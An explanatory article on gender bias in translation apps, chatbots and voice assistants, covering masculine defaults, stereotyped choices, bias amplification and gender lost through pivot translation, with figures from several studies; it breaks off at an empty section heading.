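# Gender bias and gender defaults in translation apps, chatbots and voice assistants

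## Where an app has to choose a gender

Gender bias in translation apps, chatbots and voice assistants is their tendency to present people, or themselves, as male or female in a lopsided way. Much of it comes from small choices that the software cannot avoid. In many languages, a writer has to mark a person as a man or a woman where English does not require it, and an assistant that speaks aloud needs a voice.

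The English sentence "I am a doctor" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, but Spanish has two forms of the word "doctor". Most readers will assume that *Soy médico* comes from a man, while *Soy médica* comes from a woman. A human translator who didn't know the speaker's gender would probably ask. An app that shows a single translation has to choose, and it usually chooses the masculine form, according to Fairslator's *10 things you should know about gender bias in machine translation*, a guide from the maker of a tool that asks users which gender they mean.

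A similar choice arises when a voice assistant first speaks after setup. Alexa+, the newer version of Amazon's assistant, has eight voices. Amazon chooses the one new users hear first, which a technology column on ArcaMax identifies as "Feminine 1, upbeat". In ChatGPT's mobile app, users pick a voice themselves before their first spoken conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. The page's steps for the web version don't include this choice. The nine main voices have names and short descriptions (Cove is "Composed and direct") but no gender labels.

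The default is what a user gets without making a choice. In the Spanish example, it is a word ending, and in Alexa's case, it is the assistant's voice.

### How languages mark gender

How often a translation app has to choose a gender depends on the language pair. In their research survey *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2021) sort languages into three groups by how much their grammar and vocabulary mark gender.

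Turkish and Finnish are genderless languages. They have separate words for some relatives (Finnish *sisko* is "sister" and *veli* is "brother"), but each uses one pronoun for both "he" and "she", *o* in Turkish and *hän* in Finnish. Basque is also genderless, and *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) provides new benchmarks for it.

English has gendered pronouns but only a few gendered nouns, such as "waiter" and "waitress". Most nouns for people, like "doctor", "teacher" and "friend", can refer to anyone. Linguists call English a notional gender language.

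Spanish, German and Hindi have grammatical gender, which means that nouns, adjectives or verbs have masculine and feminine forms. Gender is only a convention for objects (the moon is masculine in German and feminine in French), but for people it can show whether someone is male or female. In German, a male doctor is an *Arzt* and a female doctor is an *Ärztin*. In Hindi, the verb can show the speaker's gender. A man says *main jata hoon* for "I go", and a woman says *main jati hoon*. In Spanish, "he is a good friend" is *él es un buen amigo* and "she is a good friend" is *ella es una buena amiga*, with the article, adjective and noun all changing. Turkish uses the same sentence for both, *o iyi bir arkadaş*.

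A translation sometimes has to specify a person's gender when the source text is gender-ambiguous, meaning it does not show whether the person is a man or a woman. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (Garg, Gheini and colleagues, 2024), based on work done largely at Apple, uses the example "The secretary was angry with the boss". Either person could be a man or a woman, so Spanish has four valid versions, and a sentence with *n* such people has 2ⁿ. Words must also agree in gender, so if the secretary is *la secretaria*, "angry" must be *enojada*, whatever the gender of the boss.

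Human translators face this choice too. Daphne du Maurier never reveals whether the cook in *Rebecca* is a man or a woman, but Savoldi and colleagues report that translators into five languages with grammatical gender each had to make the cook one or the other.

In principle, an app can choose the right gender if the source contains a gender cue, meaning a word or ending that shows a person's gender. Slator's *Bias in Machine Translation*, an article by Fairslator's founder, gives the example of "she is our new doctor", where the pronoun shows which German form to use, and contrasts it with "I am your new doctor", which has no cue. The article concludes that no AI, however capable, could get the second sentence right except by luck, and that the only solution is to ask the user. The writer sells a product that does this, but the argument is hard to fault for a sentence on its own. It is weaker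 when the app has more context, such as the preceding paragraph or the user's earlier messages in a chat.

### What the software does

A neural translation model learns from a very large number of sentences paired with human translations. It converts the source sentence into numbers, then writes the translation one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, based on the source and what it has written so far, and the app normally shows one of the most probable sequences. Early choices constrain later ones, so after *la*, a feminine noun is far more likely than a masculine one. This procedure can also exaggerate an imbalance in the training text. If 75% of the human translations render an ambiguous "nurse" as a woman, a model that always picks the more likely form will write the feminine 100% of the time. These figures are a hypothetical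 example from Fairslator, but any system that keeps only its top candidate exaggerates an imbalance in the same way.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from text that has no translation attached. They are trained to predict the next word, then to follow instructions, including requests to translate. For gender, their most important feature is that a prompt can include a whole document, an earlier conversation, or a note that the speaker is a woman. Even so, *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers and found broad agreement that language models, both commercial and open, still reinforced stereotypes and defaulted to masculine forms. The search for papers ended in December 2024, so the models they studied are several generations old. Chatbots also write text of their own, and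 to welcome a user in Spanish with the usual word, they must choose between *bienvenido* and *bienvenida*.

A speech synthesiser turns text into sound. Developers commonly train it on recordings of a person so that it can read new sentences in that person's voice. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* recounts that the company selected actors for ChatGPT's first five voices and flew them to San Francisco to record in June and July 2023. In the simplest arrangement, one program transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply and the synthesiser reads it out. ChatGPT's newest voice mode, Live, can instead listen and speak at the same time. Either way, the user hears a voice that the company prepared in advance.

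People hear synthetic voices as male or female, even though the voices have no sex. National Geographic describes an experiment in which participants booked a flight or took a financial survey with the help of voices of varying pitch. They immediately decided whether each voice was male or female and judged it accordingly, and were more likely to call the female-sounding voices "delicate" and "empathetic". Leaving gender labels off a voice menu, as OpenAI does, therefore does not stop listeners from assigning a gender to each voice.

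### Four faults

Products get gender wrong in four ways, and a fix for one may not help with another. For example, asking the user "he or she?" doesn't help when the text already contains "she" and the system ignores it.

A system invents a gender when the source leaves it open and the translation specifies one. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* acknowledged in 2018 that Google Translate used to do this with Turkish, making the sentence that means "he/she is a doctor" masculine and the matching sentence about a nurse feminine. The same pattern appeared in February 2025, when Savoldi and colleagues gave Google Translate and DeepL the Finnish for "*Hän* is a doctor. *Hän* is a nurse" and both returned a male doctor and a female nurse. A masculine default is a tendency to use the masculine form when the source gives no gender cue, while a stereotyped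 choice follows the gender associated with a job or trait, as with the female nurse. Either could produce the male doctor, so that translation doesn't show which one did.

Dropping a stated gender is a clearer error, because the correct answer is in the text. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) built a test from English sentences about people in roles that go against gender stereotypes, such as "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", where "her" shows that the doctor is a woman. Their program checked whether the translated word for "doctor" had a feminine form. They tested four commercial and two academic systems translating into eight languages, and found all six significantly prone to such errors in every language.

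Fairslator, by contrast, rates machines as "pretty good" at using context, and gives "she is a doctor" as an example. The two views are compatible because the short sentence mentions only one person, while in the longer one the system has to work out which of two people "her" refers to, and the stereotype suggests the wrong one. Language models still have this problem. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), which examines such models, defines gender bias as relying on learned statistical patterns over what the context shows. It reports that even where a pronoun gives the gender, the translation often seems to follow the pattern.

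Sometimes the gender an app has to guess is the user's own, even though the user could supply it. This happens with any first-person sentence that needs a gendered form, such as "I am a student" or "I am happy", which in French is *je suis heureux* for a man and *je suis heureuse* for a woman. Such sentences are common in speech. A wrong guess misgenders the user, which means referring to them by a gender that is not theirs. Chatbots can make the same mistake when they address someone. An app that translates speech aloud has to choose both a grammatical form for the speaker and a voice.

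The remaining fault concerns the assistant's own voice. A company may offer voices of only one gender, or offer several and make one gender the default. 9to5Mac reported that Alexa, Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana all once had a female voice that users could not change to a male one. Assistants now offer more voices, so the open question is mostly about the default. No gender is the correct choice, and a female voice gives no false information about anyone, so the objection to it has to rest on what listeners infer from repeatedly hearing women's voices in that role.

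### Two kinds of harm

Researchers divide the damage into two kinds. The first, representational harm, is harm to how a group is portrayed. Savoldi and colleagues' 2021 survey divides this into leaving people out and stereotyping them. A translation that turns most of the women in a text into men leaves women out, and a system with no neutral forms leaves out people who are neither men nor women. Stereotyping can occur even when the pronouns are correct. In Italian, *professore* and *professoressa* are the masculine and feminine forms of the same word, yet an English translation may give "He is a professor" for the man and "She is a teacher" for the woman.

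The other kind of harm is a gap in quality of service, where the product works worse for one group than for another. In the survey's example, a woman who translates her own biography has to find and correct the masculine forms, while a man with the same career can use the output as it is. Savoldi and colleagues count this as a form of allocational harm, the withholding of resources or opportunities from a group, because they consider a translation service a resource.

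The same output often causes both kinds of harm. The woman whose biography came out masculine has to spend time correcting it, and if she misses an error, her readers see one fewer woman in her profession. Of the 108 papers in the 2025 review that explicitly dealt with gender bias, 58 discussed possible harm to disadvantaged groups. The other 50 treated the bias as a problem of data or of differences between languages.

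### Why the default matters when a setting can change it

Users can often change a voice assistant's default voice, but many do not. Bilal and Barfield (2021), in *Voice Switching in Voice-Enabled Digital Assistants*, surveyed 31 users and found that nearly 39% had switched the voice, while the rest had kept the original. All the women and most of the men had a female voice at the time. The sample is far too small to give a reliable rate, and people may keep a voice because they like it. Most participants said the voice's gender had not influenced their decision about switching. But if people mostly do not choose a voice for its gender, the company's default largely determines which gender they hear.

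Changing a setting also takes some effort, and the change may not apply to every device. On an iPhone, the voice options are in the Siri section of the Settings app. Alexa users can change the voice by asking, but according to Amazon's *Personalize Alexa's Voice Responses*, the change applies to only one device, so a household with three speakers has to make it three times.

A wrong gender in a translation is harder to correct than an assistant's voice because the user has to notice the error first. Anyone can hear the voice, but people who cannot read Spanish, who are the most likely to need the app, will not see that a Spanish ending is wrong. A woman may introduce herself as a man and never find out. Defaults also affect people who have no setting to change. If a website automatically translates a page about a female physicist and gives her masculine job titles, neither she nor her readers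 chose the form, and the readers may not realise that a machine wrote it.

Companies can also avoid a default by making the user choose or by showing more than one answer. Apple has asked new users to pick Siri's voice since iOS 14.5, and Google Translate has shown feminine and masculine versions side by side for some queries since 2018. But according to Google's help page, several languages have the paired versions for single words, and fewer have them for short phrases and sentences. For everything else, the app still shows one translation, with whatever gender the model gave it.

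## How translation picks a gender when the source gives none

Suppose an app translates "The doctor is tired" into Spanish with no other text to go on. It can write *El médico está cansado*, about a man, or *La médica está cansada*, about a woman. The result depends on the probabilities the model has learned, since nobody wrote a rule for this sentence.

### How a majority becomes a rule

In an example with invented figures, 70% of the human translations in the training text make a doctor of unstated gender masculine and 30% make the doctor feminine. The model writes the article first, giving *El* a probability of about 0.7 and *La* about 0.3, and it picks *El*. That choice settles the doctor's gender, because Spanish grammar then requires a masculine noun and adjective, so *médico* and *cansado* follow.

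Translation systems often compare whole sentences instead of choosing one word at a time, but the result here is the same. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. If each of the three words after the article has a probability of 0.9, the masculine sentence has a probability of 0.7 × 0.9³, or about 0.51, and the feminine one has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 0.22. The last three words contribute the same factor to both, so the ratio between the sentences is still 7 to 3, the same as between *El* and *La*.

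If a thousand people enter the sentence, all of them get a translation with a male doctor. A 51% majority would have had the same effect, because the system picks the top-ranked candidate however small its lead. Researchers call this bias amplification.

Real output is less uniform because the other words in a sentence shift the probabilities. Hackenbuchner and colleagues measured this effect in 2024, according to a paper in the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2026). When role names such as "mechanic" stood alone, 95% of the translations were masculine, compared with 82% when the same words stood in full sentences. The gender of "coordinator" and "musician", among other words, changed with the context.

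Chatbots usually choose each word at random, weighted by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely word. At a temperature of 1, the chances equal the model's probabilities, so seven users in ten would get the male doctor. At a lower temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With *T* = 0.2, the masculine article's chance rises from 70% to 0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or 98.6%, and at a temperature of zero the software always chooses it.

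Researchers tend to set the temperature at or near zero so that others can repeat their tests. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* acknowledges that people normally use language models at higher settings. The tests therefore show which form a model ranks first, and they may make a chatbot's everyday answers look more uniform than they are. The randomness at higher settings may give a user *La médica*, but that answer is still a guess.

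### Telling a masculine default from a stereotype

Translating "doctor" as masculine fits both a masculine default and a stereotype, but the two lead to different Spanish translations of "The nurse is tired." A masculine default gives *El enfermero está cansado*, while a stereotyped choice gives *La enfermera está cansada*. Similarly, the hairdresser in "The hairdresser is late" becomes *el peluquero* by default and *la peluquera* by stereotype.

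Both habits can come from the same procedure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that masculine words for people are four times as common in the training text as feminine ones. For a job with no particular association, the odds are 4 to 1 and the model picks the masculine. If "librarian" goes with feminine forms three times as readily as the average job does, the odds narrow to 4 to 3, but the model still picks the masculine every time. If the factor for "nurse" is ten, the odds become 4 to 10 and the model always picks the feminine. A model can therefore have learned that people associate librarians with women and still never produce a female librarian.

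Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, counted both habits in four systems. They used 120 sentences from Stanovsky and colleagues' English test. Each sentence has two people and one pronoun, as in "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery". "She" is the mechanic, and the clerk's gender is not given. Of the 120 people whose gender is left open, 60 have jobs that people associate with men and 60 have jobs associated with women.

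| System | Masculine forms for the 60 people in "men's" jobs | Feminine forms for the 60 people in "women's" jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 60 | 46 |
| DeepL | 59 | 40 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 53 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46 | 41 |

A system that always used the masculine would score 60 and 0, and one that always followed the stereotype would score 60 and 60. All four systems fall between these points. Google Translate broke with the stereotype 14 times, always by making someone in a "women's" job masculine, while DeepSeek-V3 made someone in a "men's" job feminine 14 times.

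These sentences probably exaggerate the stereotype, however. Xu and Mendes chose sentences in which the pronoun clashes with the job of the person it refers to, as with the female mechanic. If a system wrongly attaches "she" to the clerk, it makes the clerk feminine because of the pronoun, not the job. Mistakes about the pronoun were common, since the systems gave the person it referred to the right gender only 52% to 68% of the time. A cleaner test needs sentences with no gendered pronoun.

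### Google Translate in 2018

Some languages use a single word for "he" and "she", so a sentence can leave a person's gender unstated. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles from US labour statistics into the pattern "he/she is an engineer" in 12 languages, including Finnish, Turkish, Japanese and Swahili. They translated the sentences into English with Google Translate and counted the pronouns.

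Averaged over all jobs and languages, 58.9% of the translations had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one. The program found no pronoun in the rest. The results varied widely by source language. Translations from Malay were 88% male and 4% female, while those from Finnish were 57% male and 34% female. Basque sentences mostly came out neutral. The results also varied by type of job, with 72% male and 4% female pronouns in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with 50% and 23% in healthcare.

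To check whether these numbers merely reflect who does the jobs, Prates and colleagues compared Google Translate's output with US employment figures. Women made up an average of 35.9% of workers in the listed occupations, three times the share of female pronouns in the translations. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because every neutral translation lowers the female share. Among translations that used "he" or "she", 16.6% used "she", still less than half of 35.9%. US employment is also an odd benchmark for sentences in Malay or Yoruba, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it fully.

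One of the study's supposedly neutral sentences contains a gender cue. In the Hungarian *ő egy ápolónő*, the ending *-nő* means "woman", so the translation "she's a nurse" was correct, although Prates and colleagues present it as an example of stereotyping.

One study tested 21 adjectives and found that "guilty" never produced a female pronoun, while "happy" and "shy" produced slightly more female pronouns than male ones. Google said in December 2018 that its model had leaned towards the masculine for "strong" and "doctor", and towards the feminine for "beautiful" and "nurse". In a sentence about a strong nurse, the adjective and the job would therefore suggest different genders. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) tested such combinations in Hungarian sentences and found that the job influenced the English pronoun more than the adjective did.

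A gender added in one translation can also carry over into the next. Prates and colleagues noted that Google Translate typically went through English when it translated between two other languages, a method called pivot translation. If the Finnish *hän* becomes "he" on the way to Portuguese, the second step starts from a sentence about a man and will probably keep the masculine. Prates and colleagues suggested that their results might extend to such translations but did not test this.

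### Language models and current translation apps

The 2018 figures describe an older version of Google's app, which now shows both a feminine and a masculine translation for some queries. Many people also translate with chatbots now. But when researchers ask for a single translation, they still usually get the masculine.

The most recent measurements, published by Xu, Mendes and Hsu in the EAMT proceedings, date from late February and early March 2026. They tested eight systems by translating the Chinese sentence "I recently got acquainted with a professor", and versions of it with 44 other jobs, into European Portuguese. The Chinese doesn't indicate the person's gender, but Portuguese requires either *um professor* or *uma professora*. The masculine share averaged 86%, ranging from 78% for Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, to 93% for DeepSeek V3.2. It was 82% for both Google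 Translate and GPT-5.2, 87% for DeepL and 89% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* measured a similar masculine default, roughly 85%, in two open models.

The language models had no clear advantage over the translation apps on this task, which is unsurprising because the sentence contains no clue about gender.

A Turkish test gave similar results, with more sentences but messier data. Deniz Albayrak's WinoTR, published in the same EAMT volume in June 2026, adapts Stanovsky and colleagues' test to Turkish. It has 4,752 sentences about 40 occupations. A third contain no gender cue, and the rest contain the Turkish word for "man" or "woman". Google Translate, DeepL and OpenAI's GPT-4o translated them into German and Spanish between May and July 2025.

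Without a cue, 62.9% of the translations matched the stereotype for the job. Most of these matches could come from a plain masculine default rather than from stereotyping. A system that used the masculine for everyone would match the stereotype in every "men's" job and in none of the "women's" jobs, so it would score 50% if the list contained equal numbers of each. The results for single jobs fit this explanation. Lawyers came out masculine every time and doctors 99.5% of the time, while editors, tailors and writers, which the test classes as women's jobs, never came out feminine.

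Albayrak also reports a feminine share of 17.3%. The paper's text gives this as the share for "women's" jobs, while the results table appears to give it for all jobs. Either way, it is well below half. The program that labelled the translations could not reliably identify the gender in about 43% of them, and it recorded a masculine form when every method of matching the Turkish word to its translation failed. Albayrak accepts that this may slightly inflate the masculine figures.

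*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, a March 2026 study of Basque, covers the widest range of systems. Its new test set, also adapted from Stanovsky and colleagues, has 1,827 Basque sentences that each mention at least one occupation. The researchers dropped many of the English originals because sentences that differ only in "he" or "she" become identical in Basque. Fifteen systems translated the set into Spanish, and fourteen of them also translated it into French. They included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Google Translate, the Basque Government's translator Itzuli, and Latxa, a family of language models adapted to Basque. A language model then picked out the job titles, with 95.5% accuracy in a hand check of 100 sentences.

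Every system favoured the masculine in both languages. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems mostly translated as feminine. Housekeepers, tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers are nearly all women in the Basque Country, but the systems still tended to translate these occupations as masculine. Most "women's" jobs are like the librarian in the invented odds, with an association with women that is too weak to overcome the masculine's initial lead.

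All these tests use short sentences that researchers wrote or adapted for the purpose, mostly about people at work. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), also published in March, covers more varied English. The name stands for Contextual Gender Annotation, a set of rules for marking, word by word, what a text reveals about each person's gender. A linguist applied the rules to an existing collection of English sentences and marked 1,559 references to people. The context left the gender open in 909 of them (58%), so the problem is not confined to test sentences about occupations.

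Two systems translated the sentences into Italian: TowerInstruct, a language model tuned for translation, and mBART, an older translation model. Many of the open references stayed ungendered, because Italian often leaves out the pronoun and some adjectives have the same form for both genders. When a reference did become gendered, TowerInstruct made it masculine 215 times (86%) and feminine 35 times, while mBART used the masculine 221 times (88%) and the feminine 29 times. These masculine shares are close to the result for Chinese and Portuguese, although the languages, sentences and method are different.

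One of the study's examples shows that the choice of gender may be inconsistent even within a sentence. For "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct used the feminine *asciutta* for "dry" and the masculine *bravo* for "nice", though both words describe the same person. The model chose the likelier ending for each word without first assigning a gender to the person addressed.

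*Gender Resolution in Google Translate and ChatGPT* (Oprea, 2025) compares how the two products translate 175 sentences that leave the gender open. Oprea wrote the sentences using job titles, adjectives, high-prestige words and a genderless source language, among other things. Both systems translated them into five languages, and she coded the results by hand. Both repeatedly defaulted to masculine forms, though how much depended on the target language and the type of sentence. ChatGPT more often added a version in the other gender, but its first translation followed much the same pattern as Google Translate's, so someone who copies only the first answer gains little by using ChatGPT instead. Oprea presents the study as a description of how the products handled these sentences at one moment, not as an estimate of how often they default to masculine forms in general.

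### Is the masculine simply the correct form?

There is a reasonable case for defaulting to the masculine in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, where grammar prescribes it for mixed groups and for people in general. *Los investigadores* can mean a team of male researchers, but it is also the ordinary way to say "the researchers". On this view, an app that uses the masculine when the source gives no gender is following the rules of the language, and its translation implies nothing about anyone's gender.

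*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* examined 363 Spanish sentences from news, travel and children's reference texts that mention people in a gendered form. About 60% contained a masculine form that did not refer specifically to men. Training text like this is full of masculine forms, often in sentences about women as well as men, and has no labels to distinguish the two uses. This could plausibly explain why translation models seem to favor masculine forms. It also means that some masculine translations, such as *los investigadores* for "the researchers", are what a careful human would write and should not count as errors.

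However, the generic masculine convention is far too narrow to support this defence. "I recently got acquainted with a professor" refers to a specific person the speaker has met. In Portuguese, the speaker would say *uma professora* if that person were a woman, so a listener would take *um professor* to mean a man. The masculine translations that made up 86% of that test are therefore statements about individuals, not generic masculines. The defence doesn't fit Google Translate's English output in 2018 either, since English has "they" for a person of unknown gender. A system that only followed the grammatical convention would also make nurses masculine.

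Even where the masculine is grammatically correct, readers may not take it as neutral. Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues tested this in *Generically Intended, but Specifically Interpreted* (2008). People read a sentence about a group, such as social workers or mechanics, then judged whether a second sentence mentioning some of the men or some of the women in the group was a sensible continuation. In French and German, where the first sentence used the masculine plural, readers accepted sentences about men more readily than sentences about women, even for jobs that people associate with women. English readers, who saw nouns with no gender, relied on the job's gender stereotype.

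The result is consistent with a lean towards men and doesn't show that readers ruled women out. It also concerns groups, where the generic masculine is most natural. Still, it weakens the idea that a masculine form makes no difference as long as the grammar allows it. A grammatically correct translation from English into French can lead readers to picture men even when the English gives no gender.

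Researchers who count masculine forms have to decide whether to treat them as neutral. Rescigno and colleagues label them all as masculine. When the source leaves gender open, they don't call an individual masculine translation a mistake, since the sentence is acceptable. Their evidence of bias is the imbalance across the whole set, which is 215 to 35 in favour of the masculine. This approach seems right, because grammar can justify any one of the masculine choices but is a much weaker explanation for the total.

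### Does the output mirror the workforce?

The other common defence is that the software only reflects the world. More men than women are carpenters, so the word "carpenter" will usually be translated with a masculine form. If this fully explained the choice of gender, the share of feminine forms for each job would roughly follow the share of women who do it.

The systems' use of feminine forms is loosely related to the share of women in each job. The Basque researchers compared each system's output with the Basque public employment service's figures for July 2025, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 when jobs with more women always get proportionally more feminine forms and 0 when there is no such tendency. For Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest value, 0.49, followed by the open translation model NLLB-200 with 0.44, Google Translate with 0.39 and Claude Sonnet 4 with 0.19. In GPT-5's case,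 a straight-line relationship accounts for about 24% of the variation between jobs (0.49 squared).

The adapted Latxa models' gender choices matched the local job market more closely than those of the Llama models they came from. For the larger model, adaptation raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.41. So these systems do learn something about which jobs men and women hold, and text in the local language appears to help.

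But a correlation can be high even when the frequencies themselves are badly wrong. A system that made 2% of carpenters and 10% of nurses feminine would rank the two jobs correctly but still leave out nearly all the women. So the researchers also compared the frequency of masculine forms with the actual share of men in each job. Their measure is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when the masculine frequency is twice the share of men. In Spanish, housekeepers scored an average of 23.4 across the systems. Only 3.5% of Basque housekeepers are men, so a system that always used the masculine would score 27.6. Overuse of the feminine was rare and small. The systems made nurses feminine slightly more often than the statistics would justify, with a score of 0.18.

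The Chinese sentences allow another check. Xu, Mendes and Hsu selected their 45 jobs so that a third are mostly men's, a third mostly women's and a third fairly balanced in US data. Women make up about half of the workers in the average job on the list, and more than half in 24 of the 45. A system that had learned the US workforce perfectly, and then always chose the likelier gender, would have used the feminine 24 times. The eight systems used it between 3 and 10 times. Amplification on its own can't produce that result, because it would exaggerate women's majorities as much as men's. The text that the models learned from must already lean further towards the masculine than the workforce does, or something else in their training must push them that way. (The jobs' gender balance may differ in China and Portugal, but hardly by enough to close such a gap.)

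Farkas and Németh compared Google Translate's English versions of Hungarian job sentences with employment data from both language areas and with a Hungarian survey on whether people see particular jobs as masculine or feminine. They found bias against both genders, though far more often against women. The translations were closer to the survey than to the employment data. If this result holds more widely, the models have learned how people talk about jobs rather than who does them.

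Matching the gender split of a job's workforce would not necessarily serve people better, because it produces more errors than always picking the likelier gender. Among 70 men and 30 women in a hypothetical job, an app that always uses the masculine would misgender all 30 women. An app that picked the masculine at random 70% of the time and the feminine 30% of the time would misgender, on average, 21 women and 21 men, or 42 people in total.

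## How translation loses a gender that the source states

There are three ways translation software can lose a gender that the source text states. It may translate through an intermediate language that doesn't mark the gender. It may translate each sentence separately, so that a cue in the previous sentence isn't part of the model's input. Or the input may include the cue, but the model still produces the form it would have produced without it, usually the masculine.

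### When the loss does no harm

Losing a gender in translation is not always an error. The Spanish *amiga* means a female friend, and most people would translate it into English as "friend". The English reader learns less, but nothing in the translation is false. *Gender Lost In Translation* (Cabrera and Niehues, 2023) likewise treats the loss as unproblematic when the target language is genderless, as Hungarian is. The loss becomes a problem when the target language requires a gender, because the software then has to choose one. If it translates *amiga* into French as *ami*, the reader will believe that the friend is a man.

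Hindi verbs often show the subject's gender, but in past-tense sentences with an object the verb usually agrees with the object instead, so "he wrote a letter" and "she wrote a letter" are both *usne chitthi likhi*. *Cultural Fidelity in English-to-Hindi Translation* (2026) treats this as a loss worth avoiding and tests two remedies on GPT-4o-mini and the Indian translation model Sarvam. One selects candidate translations that use this grammar less, and the other adds small words that show the gender. Human judges found that the added words preserved the gender much more often but made the Hindi less fluent. For most sentences, the added words don't seem worth the loss of fluency, since Hindi speakers leave the gender out too. They may be worth it in a story about a man and a woman where only "he" and "she" show who did what.

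### By way of English

Suppose a German article mentions *die Historikerin*, "the historian", where the ending *-in* shows that she is a woman. A pivot translation into French first produces the English phrase "the historian", which loses the gender. The second model receives only the English and must produce either *l'historien* or *l'historienne*. It wrongly produces the masculine.

Neither step is wrong by itself. "The historian" is the normal English translation, and *l'historien* is an acceptable French translation of "the historian". A company that tested the two models separately might find no fault in either.

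Sometimes the English keeps the gender. *Meine Schwester* becomes "my sister" and then *ma sœur*. A pronoun can also preserve the gender, as in "The historian says she is tired", if the second model uses it.

Developers accept these losses because pivoting through English saves a lot of work. Translating directly among 50 languages, with a separate model for each direction, would take 50 × 49 = 2,450 models. Pivoting takes 98, one into English and one out of it for each of the other 49 languages. Many language pairs also have too few human translations to train a good direct model, while most languages have more text paired with English.

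In 2020, the journalist Kayser-Bril tested Google Translate for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated systems, and reported the results in *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*. He took the masculine and feminine forms of 11 occupations in German, French, Italian, Spanish and Polish and translated each into the other four languages. Of the 440 translations, 182 (41%) were wrong, and most of the errors turned a feminine form into a masculine one. For example, *die Präsidentin*, a female president, became *il presidente* in Italian. The reverse could happen in jobs that people associate with women, as when *der Krankenpfleger*, a male nurse, became *l'infirmière* in French. Google had marked 68 of the wrong translations as "verified", its label for translations that several volunteers had agreed were correct.

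A Google spokesperson told Kayser-Bril that the company used English as a bridge and that gender could get lost there. The French *le chef* ("the boss") had also come out in German as *der Führer*, because the English step produced "leader".

One of the article's examples is weaker than the rest. Google Translate rendered *vier Historikerinnen und Historiker*, "four historians" with both genders named, as *cuatro historiadores*. Kayser-Bril concludes that the women have vanished, but the Spanish masculine plural can include women. The translation still loses the German writer's explicit mention of women, though this is a smaller loss than turning a female president into a man. The test also used isolated words and short phrases, and Kayser-Bril notes that Google Translate sometimes got the gender right in longer text, especially when nearby words were feminine.

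Cabrera and Niehues tested how much the choice of pivot language matters. They trained models on transcripts of TED talks with no paired French and Italian sentences, then had the models translate between those two languages. Every source sentence made the gender clear. The hardest sentences were those in which speakers described themselves. In the Italian for "I felt alienated", for example, the participle shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but the English doesn't. With English as the pivot, the model they examined most closely got 19% of the feminine words right and 49% of the masculine ones. With Spanish, which marks the gender in such sentences (*me sentí alienada*), the figures were 29% and 46%. These scores are low partly because using a different word from the reference translation counted as a failure.

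German did no better than English as a pivot in these sentences, with 18% for feminine words and 50% for masculine ones. German has three grammatical genders, but a participle in this position has the same form for everyone (*ich fühlte mich entfremdet*). A pivot language can preserve the gender only if it marks it on the same word as the source does.

Translating directly between French and Italian, without an English sentence in between, raised the model's score for feminine words about the speaker by only one percentage point, to 20%. The model had trained on pairs with English and had never seen French paired with Italian. It seems to have learned to connect them in a way that lost much of the same information as translating through English.

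Some consumer products still pivot through English. Google's *Translation*, a guide for app developers, says that its on-device models do this when neither language is English, and that it can affect quality. Google Translate uses the same models offline, so a traveller who translates from German to French without a connection gets a pivot translation. Firefox also translates on the user's device. Mozilla's *Overview* of the system says that it translates from Spanish to French through English if it has no direct model, and that English is the only pivot language it uses.

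It is harder to tell what online services do. In December 2025, Google announced that its Gemini language model would improve text translation in Google Translate, but the launch covered translation between English and nearly 20 languages, not pairs such as German and French. Three students, Murat, Desforges and Duhamel, report anecdotally in *From data to discrimination* (2025) that DeepL translated a French sentence about a supportive female partner into a Russian sentence about a male one. Translating through English would explain this, because "my partner" drops the gender that the French "my" gave, but a direct translation could go wrong in the same way.

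### One sentence or message at a time

A program that translates each sentence separately can lose a gender even without translating through a third language. For example, a program might translate "The surgeon arrived late. She was tired." into Spanish. The first sentence has no gender cue, so the program writes *El cirujano llegó tarde*. The second has "she", so the program writes *Estaba cansada*. Each translation is reasonable alone, but together they suggest that a male surgeon arrived late and that some woman was tired.

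Translation is especially likely to lose gender in chats, because people leave out what they have just said. Someone might write "I like my new boss, she's funny" and then "Very strict, though." If the app translates the second message into Spanish alone, it has no pronoun to show the boss's gender and will probably produce the masculine *Pero muy estricto*.

A better model alone can't fix this, because the gender cue isn't in its input. The developer has to supply more of the text. Cabrera and Niehues mention an early attempt by Basta and colleagues, who in 2020 attached each sentence to the one before it and slightly improved the translation of gender. That would help with the strict boss example but not with the surgeon, whose gender appears only in the following sentence.

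This limit matters less for people who paste the full text into a chatbot, but a model may not use all the text it receives. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which translation models failed to use necessary context or gave weight to irrelevant words instead.

### When the cue is in the same sentence

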